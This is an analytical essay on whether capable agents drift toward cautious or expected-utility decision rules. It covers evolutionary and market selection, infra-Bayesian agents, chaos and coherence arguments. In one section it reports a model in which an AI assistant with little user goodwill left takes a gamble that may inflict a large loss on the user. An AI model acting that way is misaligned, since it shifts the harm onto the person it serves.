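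Some risks speed up growth. In *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, Heller and Robson (2020) consider luck that parents pass on to their offspring. In the extreme case, half of the founders and all their descendants have 4 offspring each, and the other half always have 2. The first group soon makes up nearly the whole population, which then quadruples every generation instead of tripling. Heller and Robson argue that a history of such risks may explain why people like long shots, such as lottery tickets. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) find conditions under which shared risk to fertility raises a population's growth rate if it affects the young and lowers it if it affects the old.

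### Which traders markets keep

Markets also select, since traders who bet badly lose their money to others. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, ask which traders still have a significant share of wealth in the long run. They assume *complete markets*, in which, for every possible state of the world, people can buy a security that pays off in that state. All their traders maximize expected utility, but they differ in beliefs, patience and attitudes to risk.

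The two models of the coin can represent the beliefs of two traders. The first believes that heads comes up 90% of the time, and the second believes 40%. Both have logarithmic utility, start with equal wealth and save the same share of it. Each divides these savings between a security that pays on heads and one that pays on tails, in proportion to their beliefs. After one toss that lands heads, the first trader has 69% of the wealth. A Bayesian who started with equal confidence in both models would now give the 90% model the same probability, 69%. Blume and Easley show that wealth always moves among such traders exactly as probability moves among a Bayesian's models.

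The market therefore goes wrong in the same way as the Bayesian. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the second trader ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price of the heads security settles at 0.4. A third trader who believed 60% would take everything from both. A trader who split the money equally would also do so if nobody more accurate were present, because this cautious-looking strategy amounts to believing 50%, which is closer to 60% than 40% is.

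Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

s = ln(β) − (relative entropy of the truth from the trader's beliefs)

β measures patience and, for the traders above, equals the share of wealth saved each period. A trader whose index is below someone else's eventually loses almost everything. Patience can make up for inaccuracy. A trader who knows the true odds but saves only 90% has an index of about −0.105. The trader who puts the probability at 40% and saves 99% has an index of about −0.091, and so outlasts the first.

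Attitudes to risk do not appear in the index, so risk aversion neither helps nor hurts a trader in a market of this kind. This differs from Kelly's result partly because total wealth in Blume and Easley's economy is bounded, while a Kelly bettor's wealth can grow forever. But a trader overconfident enough to assign zero probability to a state that can occur will have nothing when it does.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extend the analysis to traders who learn. Other things being equal, complete markets favor Bayesians whose models include the truth and, among those, the ones with fewer parameters to estimate. None of the traders uses a robust rule. A trader who did would act as though bad states were more likely than the evidence suggests, and would probably lose money to a trader with accurate beliefs.

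But the result may fail when markets are incomplete, and attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. Real markets are incomplete, and nobody can trade a security for a state nobody has thought of. Complete markets are therefore a small world in Savage's sense, and defenders of robust rules would expect accurate maximizers to win there.

### Where convergence holds

The models disagree about caution mainly because they make different assumptions about what agents know and what success means.

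| Model | What agents know | What counts as success | What does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzani, a model fits | The truth is among their models | Long-run average payoff | Expected utility |
| Lanzani, no model fits | Every model is wrong, but none excludes a possible outcome | Avoiding less than the safe payoff | Distrust that tracks misfit |
| Galeazzi and Rich, agents alone | A set that contains the truth | Total payoff | Regret with 3 actions, expected utility with more |
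| Galeazzi and Rich, coordination | An arbitrary set | Total payoff | MaxMinEU or regret |
| Robson | The odds of each shared condition | Long-run growth | Logarithms for shared risks |
| Blume and Easley | Beliefs of varying accuracy | Share of wealth | Accuracy and patience |

Premise 4 is too strong as a general claim. In Lanzani's model, agents stay cautious because their models keep failing, and an agent that gets better at modeling a problem becomes less cautious about it. If capability mostly means better models, more capable agents will move toward maximizing expected utility. Caution would last only if capable agents kept taking on problems their models did not fit, as a company might by entering new markets as soon as it understood the old ones.

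Even then, the agent needs feedback. Lanzani's agent measures how badly its models fit by making the same kind of choice many times, and the simulations and markets eliminate poor rules over many rounds. None of these results covers a one-off decision, which was Knight's main example of uncertainty and is the usual setting for advice about robustness. An agent could transfer a habit of caution from repeated decisions to unique ones, but these results don't show that it should.

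Cautious rules most clearly drive out maximizers in coordination games, but the maximizers in those games could not learn what the other agents were doing. Shared risk is a stronger reason to expect agents to converge on caution, because caution keeps its advantage even when agents know the odds exactly. This argument applies to agents that multiply or whose gains compound, and it favours the strategy that grows fastest, which is sometimes a risky one.

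None of these models supports satisficing. The sophisticated agent secures its safe payoff but still chooses the action with the highest robust score, and neither the simulations nor the markets include an agent that settles for a good enough option. The best-supported prediction is the more modest one that agents will do better if they learn to rely less on their models when they get plenty of feedback, have a safe option, and repeatedly find that those models fit badly.

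## Artificial agents in environments outside their models

The case for caution in artificial agents depends on how much of the world even very capable ones will be unable to model. Some researchers think current training methods leave a gap in what agents can model, and that more computing power will not close it. Against this view, there are proofs that an agent cannot do well across a wide range of tasks without an accurate model of them.

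### What training leaves out

Many artificial agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to maximize its average reward. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mathematics behind this method leaves out Knightian uncertainty. The designers choose a set of training situations, and the theory assumes that the agent will meet the same set afterwards.

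Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. It then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements resemble those of several edible ones. A neural network generalizes from the examples it has seen, so it will probably classify the mushroom as edible, while a sensible forager would leave it alone.

Lehman and colleagues find the same problem in several other standard assumptions. The usual objective multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full weight, so the agent hardly tries to avoid it. The theory also treats each attempt at a task as separate from the next, so a robot may learn to finish a little sooner by wearing out its motors. Designers also usually train one policy but deploy many copies of it. Rare weather that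 makes one driverless car fail may make hundreds fail on the same day, just as a bad year can harm many desert plants at once.

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with evolution, which they describe as "diversify-and-filter". Lineages try many ways of living, those that cannot cope die out, and each new adaptation puts other species in situations they have never met. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there. Lehman and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a driving policy trained only in the United States would work in Britain without further training, although human drivers regularly make this switch.

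The mussels are a selected example, since nobody notices the species that arrive in a new lake and die. Filtering also protects life as a whole but not the organisms it filters out, such as the simulated birds that nested just above the old flood level. Evolution is therefore a better model for a company that runs many different agents than for a single agent that wants its own plan to succeed. In one of the paper's proposals, designers would filter agents in this way by training a varied set of policies and discarding those that fail on unusual test cases.

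The paper's evidence about machines dates from January 2025, and it acknowledges that the failures of current models are "a moving target". Until shortly before it appeared, language models had failed at the ARC puzzles, which test skills that their training data hardly covers. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so their failures at that time are weak evidence about what they cannot handle now. The driving example is harder to refute, because a car that drives well in London after practicing on British roads has still relied on anticipation and training. But the car's need for British data matters little if designers can easily collect it. The argument is strongest for situations in which nobody could have collected the data beforehand.

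Lehman and colleagues argue that some policies leave an agent less fragile than others when something unforeseeable happens. An airplane that carries extra fuel is slightly worse off on a normal flight but has more options in many kinds of emergency, including ones nobody has listed. This is a good argument, but a maximizer can take the same precaution. It only has to assign some probability to something going wrong and recognize that extra fuel usually helps.

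### Limits on prediction

More intelligence and better instruments would close part of the gap, but in a *chaotic* system, where small uncertainties grow exponentially, they help surprisingly little. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimeters, with gaps L of 5 centimeters between them. Suppose the ball's position is uncertain by a small distance d. Because the disks are curved, two paths that are d apart leave a disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2dL/R apart. The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

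uncertainty after N bounces ≥ (2L/R)ᴺ × initial uncertainty = 5ᴺ × initial uncertainty

If the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, it exceeds the radius of a disk after 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, however intelligent they are. With a camera accurate to a thousandth of a millimeter, an agent could predict about six bounces, so making the camera 10,000 times more accurate would only double the number of bounces it could predict.

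The weather is also chaotic. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) report that after about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than guesses from historical averages. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Neurons sometimes behave chaotically, so even the best possible copy of a brain might stop matching the original within a second. Much of what people do is still predictable, according to the same page.

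Chaos does not always leave an agent in deep uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson explain that in simple chaotic systems, one can often predict the statistics of the motion even when its details cannot be predicted. An agent that knows how often it rains in April faces ordinary risk and can maximize expected utility. It faces deep uncertainty when the statistics themselves change unpredictably, as they do in some chaotic systems. The argument from chaos supports premise 1 mainly in those cases.

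Heninger also concludes, wrongly it seems, that an agent cannot plan a consistently successful strategy if it cannot predict what will happen. Critics discussing *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong point out that control can replace prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems can keep it in place without forecasting it far ahead. Likewise, a device that measured a pinball's position to a tenth of a millimeter and nudged the ball after every bounce would have to deal with an error of only about half a millimeter each time, however long the game lasted. An agent can also ignore whatever it doesn't need. If one action leads into chaos and another always earns the highest possible reward, the agent can take the second without ever learning anything about the first.

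Heninger's own account of professional pinball fits this reply. The best players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Suppose a shot among the disks scores 500 points on average but loses the ball half the time, while a ramp shot scores 100 and loses it one time in 100. A player who always aims for the disks will score about 1,000 points per ball, and one who always uses the ramp will score about 10,000. The ramp is the robust choice, and a player who only wants the highest average score would also choose it. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system would make plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. Chaos therefore gives capable agents a reason to prefer such plans without giving them a reason to stop maximizing.

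### A world that includes the agent

Even without chaos, an agent could not have a complete model of its world, because the world contains the agent. An exact record of the agent's own memory would fill that memory, leaving no room for anything else. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains other systems at least as complex as the agent. They conclude that no set of hypotheses small enough to compute with can include the exact truth. Strictly speaking, every real agent's model is therefore misspecified.

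This argument holds however capable the agent becomes, but it is weaker than it sounds. A robot arm needs an accurate model of its own reach and strength, but not of the contents of its memory, and an agent whose model is wrong about irrelevant details may still choose the best action every time. Lanzani's agent would hardly distrust such a model, since it would fit the data almost perfectly.

Errors matter more when other agents respond to what they expect the agent to do. For example, human drivers may learn how a driverless car behaves and take advantage of it. Aryal and colleagues use a version of *Newcomb's problem* to model such situations. An open box contains 1 unit. A closed box contains 10 units if a predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking only the closed box yields 10a on average, and taking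 both yields 1 + 10(1 − a). Taking only the closed box is better when a is above 0.55, and the researchers' agent chose correctly both above and below that value. But they had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the agent can compare whole policies, as Savage's agent does, but doesn't show that it can cope with uncertainty.

### Competence requires a model

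An agent that does well at many tasks must know a good deal about its environment. Richens and Everitt showed that one can reconstruct how an environment behaves from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent, assuming that the agent never chooses at random and has low regret on even its worst task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends their work to agents that may choose at random and need low regret only on average.

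The proof infers what an agent knows from how it bets. Suppose that when a delivery robot presses a button, a door opens with probability 0.7. Before the robot presses the button ten times, an observer asks it to bet, for every k from 0 to 10, on whether the door will open more than k times or at most k times. A robot that bets well will choose "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upward. Nayebi's formula estimates the probability from the point where the robot switches. It takes the number of "more than" bets, subtracts one half and divides by the number of presses, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 presses, the same method gives 0.695.

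The main theorem bounds the error of such estimates, averaged over everything the agent's actions might lead to:

average error ≤ t/√n + r/c + a term of order 1/n

Here n is the number of tries in each bet, and r is the agent's average regret, the share of the best achievable chance of success that it misses. The constants t and c depend on how close to a coin flip a bet must be before the proof disregards it. For one reasonable choice, they are about 1.73 and 0.67. With those values, an agent with an average regret of 2% when each bet covers 10,000 tries must have probabilities that are right to within about 0.05 on average.

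The theorem does not apply to one-step goals. If the robot will press the button only once, it needs to know only whether the door is more likely than not to open. It would place the same bets whether the probability were 0.51 or 0.99, so its success is no evidence that it knows which.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and probabilities that never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. Nayebi relaxes the assumption that the agent can see its state. If the agent sees only part of its environment, low regret still means that it usually bets the right way when the odds clearly favor one side. It must also remember enough to tell apart two histories that look the same now but call for opposite bets. Simple bets no longer reveal the exact probabilities, but an observer can recover them by offering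 the agent a choice between each bet and lotteries with known odds.

These results count against the idea that a capable agent could rely on simple rules of thumb and know little about the world, but they are less of an objection to premise 1. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An agent may therefore have an excellent model of everything its designers thought to test, yet be unprepared for the situations that concern Lehman and colleagues. A more competent agent models more of the world well, but the theorems do not show how much it will still fail to model well.

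Having a model also does not determine which decision rule an agent follows, as Lanzani's cautious agent shows.

### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

Researchers have built caution into artificial agents through *robust reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to do well under the least favorable model in a set, much as MaxMinEU judges options by the least favorable probability distribution in a set. Lehman and colleagues object that the experimenter usually has to specify the set of models, so the training protects the agent only against dangers that someone has already imagined.

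Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and a colleague introduced in 2020, is meant for agents with misspecified models. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Elsewhere, it considers a set of alternatives without weighting them and judges each policy by its worst case among them. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent records what its policy would have earned in them, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

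Aryal and colleagues built a small working infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents. In their first test of caution, one slot machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 per play on average. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but only because the researchers had made some of them certain of one pair of probabilities. As the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed pairs as equally likely would also choose the second machine.

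Their other experiment is more informative. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 unit with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a 1,000-unit loss. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the two worlds, while each Bayesian agent starts with a definite estimate of them. The experiment measures regret against an agent that knows which world it is in.

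| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong estimate did very badly, with a median regret equivalent to more than 60 pulls of the trapped arm. *Thompson sampling*, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on a random draw from its beliefs, reduced the median only to 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided these losses, but where nearly every world was safe, its caution kept it on the worse arm. By a rough calculation, the Bayesian agent's average regret there was about 7, even including its rare disasters, compared with nearly 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

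The cautious infra-Bayesian agent did so much better only because the Bayesian agent's estimate was very bad. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, choosing that arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. An expected utility maximizer will therefore avoid the arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian agent that thought the two kinds of world equally likely would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The Bayesian agent that failed put the chance of a risky world at 1% when it was really 99%.

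Both kinds of agent also had the safe and risky worlds among their hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tests what happens when an agent gives the truth too little probability, not what happens when its model is misspecified. An infra-Bayesian agent that had never considered trapped arms would have no reason to avoid them. The program handles only simple problems with a few possible outcomes, so its success is mainly evidence that one can turn the theory into a working agent.

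### When an agent can run out of resources

An agent may also become cautious, or reckless, because it could run out of money. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that know all the odds and aim only to maximize their expected total reward. Each reward or loss changes an agent's budget, and the agent has to stop if its budget reaches zero.

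This rule gives the agent a reason to be cautious, because it loses all its future rewards if its budget runs out, and a reason to gamble, because it can never lose more than it has. In one example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer an impatient user, and its budget is the user's remaining goodwill.

| Answer | Possible effects on goodwill | Average effect | Value to the assistant with a budget of 10 and one answer left |
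|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer, which has the best average effect. When it has little goodwill and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail to avoid losing the user early. When it has little goodwill and only one answer left, it gives the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10, though the user may still suffer the whole loss. To change this, the designer would have to raise the reward for the safe answer. A larger penalty would not help, because the assistant already ignores the part of any loss that exceeds its remaining goodwill.

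The same goal therefore produces three attitudes to risk. An observer who saw only the assistant's careful questions might conclude that it was hedging or had settled for a good enough result, even though it was maximizing. Biologists face a similar problem with small birds that store extra fat in winter.

Ornia and colleagues also gave a gambling problem to five language models that were current in early 2025. The player starts with $1. In each round it can take a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, and starting with silver gives $6.50. With ten rounds, it is better to start with silver.

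All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models designed to reason at length (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to take as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver even when told to take their time.

In this small test, models that thought for longer came closer to maximizing, and the cautious answers in the short game were mistakes. This is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 4. However, Ornia and colleagues present the results only as an illustration, and the models are now old. Some of the reasoning was also shaky. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer with reasoning that left out the fact that a player cannot lose more than it has, although its three-round answer had relied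 on that fact.

A more basic problem is that the prompt told the models to maximize their expected returns. The test therefore measured how well they could follow that instruction, not whether they would maximize without it. To test that, an experimenter would have to give an agent a goal without naming a decision rule, offer it a good enough result early on, and see whether it kept looking for a better one.

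## Whether robust agents are coherent maximizers after all

Coherence arguments are meant to answer the same question as such an experiment, but through reasoning. According to these arguments, a sufficiently capable agent will act as an expected utility maximizer, whatever rule it started with, because any other way of choosing exposes it to needless losses. If this is right, the cautious agents in earlier sections are either not very capable or are maximizers described in other terms.

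### A cycle of trades

Someone in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco. They would also rather be in San Jose than in San Francisco, and in Berkeley than in San Jose. If they always pay $20 for a taxi to the city they prefer, three rides will bring them back to Berkeley $60 poorer, and the cycle can start again. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* contains the example from which this one is adapted. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. The agent prefers each trade to no trade, but the series is certain to leave it worse off. To avoid this, the traveler has to rank the cities in a consistent order, but any order will do.

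Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out how to get from such examples to a prediction about AI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
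- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.

The argument's first premise is that someone can lead an agent that violates any of these conditions into a certain loss. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses. If both are true, these systems will meet all four conditions and so act as though they maximized expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help us predict what they do, and rejects all three.

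Robust agents can violate these conditions in different ways. A MaxMinEU agent ranks every option, but its choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate independence. An agent that prefers one option to another only if it does better under every distribution in its set violates completeness.

### Options an agent cannot rank

Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's describe a maximizer's preferences without mentioning losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. A critic replied in the comments that it is easy to prove cyclic preferences are exploitable, and that Thornley was defining "coherence theorem" oddly. The two agreed on the main point, that the argument has to assume completeness.

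Completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that agents with several probability distributions can easily have such gaps. In the running example, an agent that requires agreement among its three distributions cannot rank A and B, and adding one unit to A would not change that.

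This agent might trade A for B and then trade B for A−, which is A with one unit less in every state. Neither trade goes against its preferences, yet it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent then refuses A− and keeps B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Thornley also points out that the best-developed money pumps for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how AI behaves, but does not argue this in detail.

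John Wentworth once held that agents with incomplete preferences were safe from exploitation, but now argues in *Why Not Subagents?* that they have a reason to complete those preferences. He compares such an agent to two friends sharing a pizza, each of whom can veto any exchange.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

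John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Suppose they agree to allow some of these trades, using a random draw to keep the chance of anchovy the same. If this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 on average. Once they make such agreements wherever both can gain, the pair act like a single agent with complete preferences.

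This argument assumes that the friends look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, which Wentworth acknowledges is a weakness. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* (2023), studies an agent that chooses among whole plans by a rule like Thornley's. No other sequence of choices would predictably be better by the agent's own preferences, so the agent would gain nothing from an agreement like the friends'.

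Wentworth objects that this agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. Petersen replies that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it. An agent that chooses B today over both A and a slightly improved A might choose the improved A tomorrow. Petersen seems right about what the agent prefers, but an observer who watches it carry out only one plan could not distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences.

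The evidence from language models has a similar limitation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and found that larger models gave more coherent answers. But a model that has to name one outcome cannot report a gap in its preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly criticizes the data that developers use to align models with human values. People generally have to pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them, which can make a fully rational person look error-prone. Models trained on such data may therefore learn to rank everything because of how developers collected the data, not because capable agents must.

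### Whether exploitable agents would lose anything

Bales finds the first premise unsupported even if we grant completeness, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome. Paying may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it has not suffered a certain loss.

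His case against the second premise is more practical. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies put up with this, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit it. Doing so would require knowing the board's preferences and being able to offer the right trades in the right order. It is usually easier to exploit a company by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market.

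Avoiding every possible money pump also takes effort that an AI's developers could spend on making it better at finance, and exact maximization in a detailed model of the world may require too much computation. Galeazzi and Rich similarly distinguish whether an agent could in principle suffer a guaranteed loss from whether it can expect one in its actual environment.

These points defeat the claim that advanced AI must be unexploitable, but not the weaker claim that AI systems face pressure to become more coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure on agents, not a guarantee, and Bales accepts that competition may push AI systems closer to maximizing, especially in situations they often meet. The pressure is probably stronger for an AI system than for a company's board, because strangers can question copies of a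 widely used system thousands of times, learn its preferences and look for profitable cycles.

### Other forms a mind could take

In *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon asks whether the expected utility maximizer is only one of several self-sustaining patterns. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) People who believe they should maximize get better at it, and Salamon suspects that people with a different ideal would get better at following that. An AI system that acts like a maximizer might be copying what people have written about AI.

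Salamon's tentative example of another pattern is an economy. It has no fixed utility function, because its members gain and lose influence, but it gets better at producing what people want. It also violates independence. If a flood becomes possible, the people who fear it most will spend money preparing, and will have less influence if no flood comes. The possibility of a flood therefore changes what the economy does even in years without one. Salamon admits having no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, but knows of none for how a maximizer keeps its goals intact either.

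One commenter replies that the only real test is whether someone can exploit the agent. On this view, an unexploitable agent has some utility function even if it never calculates one. Salamon answers that the theorem leaves out other reasons to be one kind of agent rather than another. For example, people may be more willing to cooperate with someone whose ethics they trust. A maximizer can take that into account too, so this answer is incomplete.

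Steven Byrnes gives a stronger reply, arguing that money pumps are a problem only for agents that care exclusively about future outcomes. An agent that also cares about how it acts can accept that its behavior is exploitable and still want to behave that way. But Byrnes grants that agents that care only about the distant future tend to have more effect on it, other things equal. Another commenter suggests treating coherence as one pressure among several, and this view fits the evidence best.

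Scott Garrabrant's example of a couple who want to be fair to each other shows what can go wrong when an agent violates independence. The couple slightly prefer moving to the man's home town over the woman's, but they would most like to decide by tossing a coin. If the coin picks her town, they may be tempted to move to his anyway, since they would choose it without a coin. They get the fairness they wanted only if they keep to the result.

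### When news changes the plan

MaxMinEU agents have the same difficulty keeping to a plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, work through a version of Ellsberg's urn with 120 balls. With the colors used earlier, 40 balls are red and 80 are black or yellow, and the agent is sure that between 30 and 50 are black. It can bet $100 on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". The first bet wins with probability 2/3, and the second with probability between 58% and 75%, depending on how many balls are yellow. The agent judges each bet by its worst case, so it chooses "black or yellow".

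Someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The chance of red is now between 44% (40/90) and 57% (40/70), and the chance of black is between 43% (30/70) and 56% (50/90). Red has the better worst case, so the agent wants to switch from black to red.

An exploiter can turn this into a money pump. Suppose the agent starts with the bet on "red or yellow" and pays $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, the agent wins the same $100 it would have won anyway, but is $1 worse off. If the ball is not yellow, the agent pays another $1 to switch from black to red. It then has the same chance of winning as if it had never traded, but is $2 worse off.

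People do something similar. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, had participants choose before and after a signal about an urn of this kind. Most of the ambiguity-averse participants considered only the outcomes still possible when they made the second choice. According to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019), no updating rule lets an ambiguity-averse agent always do this and also keep to its plans. An agent can resolve this conflict in three main ways, each with a drawback.

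The first is to look ahead. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) analyzes *consistent planning*, in which an agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. Suppose the agent can also take a safer bet that pays $100 on yellow and $50 on anything else.

| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Bet on black or yellow and keep to it | $66.67 |
| Take the safer bet | $62.50 |
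| Bet on black or yellow, then switch to red | $58.33 |

The agent likes the first plan best but knows that it would switch, so it takes the safer bet. This avoids the money pump but costs the agent about $4. The agent would also pay not to hear about the ball if that meant keeping its bet on black.

The agent can also keep to its plan by changing how it updates. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules apply Bayes' rule only to distributions that support the plan. If yellow would have paid $100, the agent planned to bet on black, so after the announcement it considers only chances of red between 44% and 50%. If yellow would have paid nothing, it planned to bet on red, so it considers only chances between 50% and 57%. The agent learns the same thing in both cases, but its beliefs depend on what yellow would have paid, even though yellow did not come up.

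Believing that red has exactly a 50% chance would fit both plans until someone offered a third option, such as $53 for either red or black, with the payoff on yellow unchanged. Beforehand, this option looks worse than the planned bet in both cases, but an agent that came to believe 50% would switch to it. To keep to its plans, the agent needs to put the chance of red at 53% or more in one case and at 47% or less in the other. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other cautious rules, including a form of minimax regret.

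This drawback seems minor for an agent that chooses policies as Savage described. It can decide in advance to bet on black and then do so, as an infra-Bayesian agent would. But this requires the agent to have planned for the news and to remember its reasons.

The third remedy restricts the agent's initial set of distributions. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes a condition called *rectangularity*, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, the set must pair every possible chance of receiving the news with every possible belief afterwards. For this urn, the agent would combine any chance of yellow from 25% to 42% with any chance of red from 44% to 57% if the ball is not yellow. It would then treat the initial chance of red as anything from 26% to 43%, although it knows exactly a third of the balls are red.

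The agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the beginning and has no reason to switch, but it does so by ignoring something it knew. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) notes that the remedy can add ambiguity in this way. The right set also depends on the order in which news arrives, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) explains, so an agent expecting to hear whether the ball was red would need a different set.

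### Robust choices as expected utility

Robust control with a single model avoids these problems because it obeys the sure-thing principle. It also makes the same choices as an ordinary maximizer with a different utility function, as do two other rules from earlier sections.

| Rule | Utility function of the equivalent maximizer |
|---|---|
| Robust control with one model | −exp(−λu) |
| Maximizing long-run growth | Logarithm of wealth |
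| Maximizing the chance of meeting a threshold | 1 if the outcome meets it, 0 if not |

With λ at 0.05, for example, the first function gives A an expected utility of about −0.20, B −0.06 and C −0.13, so the maximizer chooses B, as the robust control agent does. These descriptions are informative because one utility function covers all of the agent's choices, so someone who has measured λ in one problem can use it to predict the agent's choice in the next.

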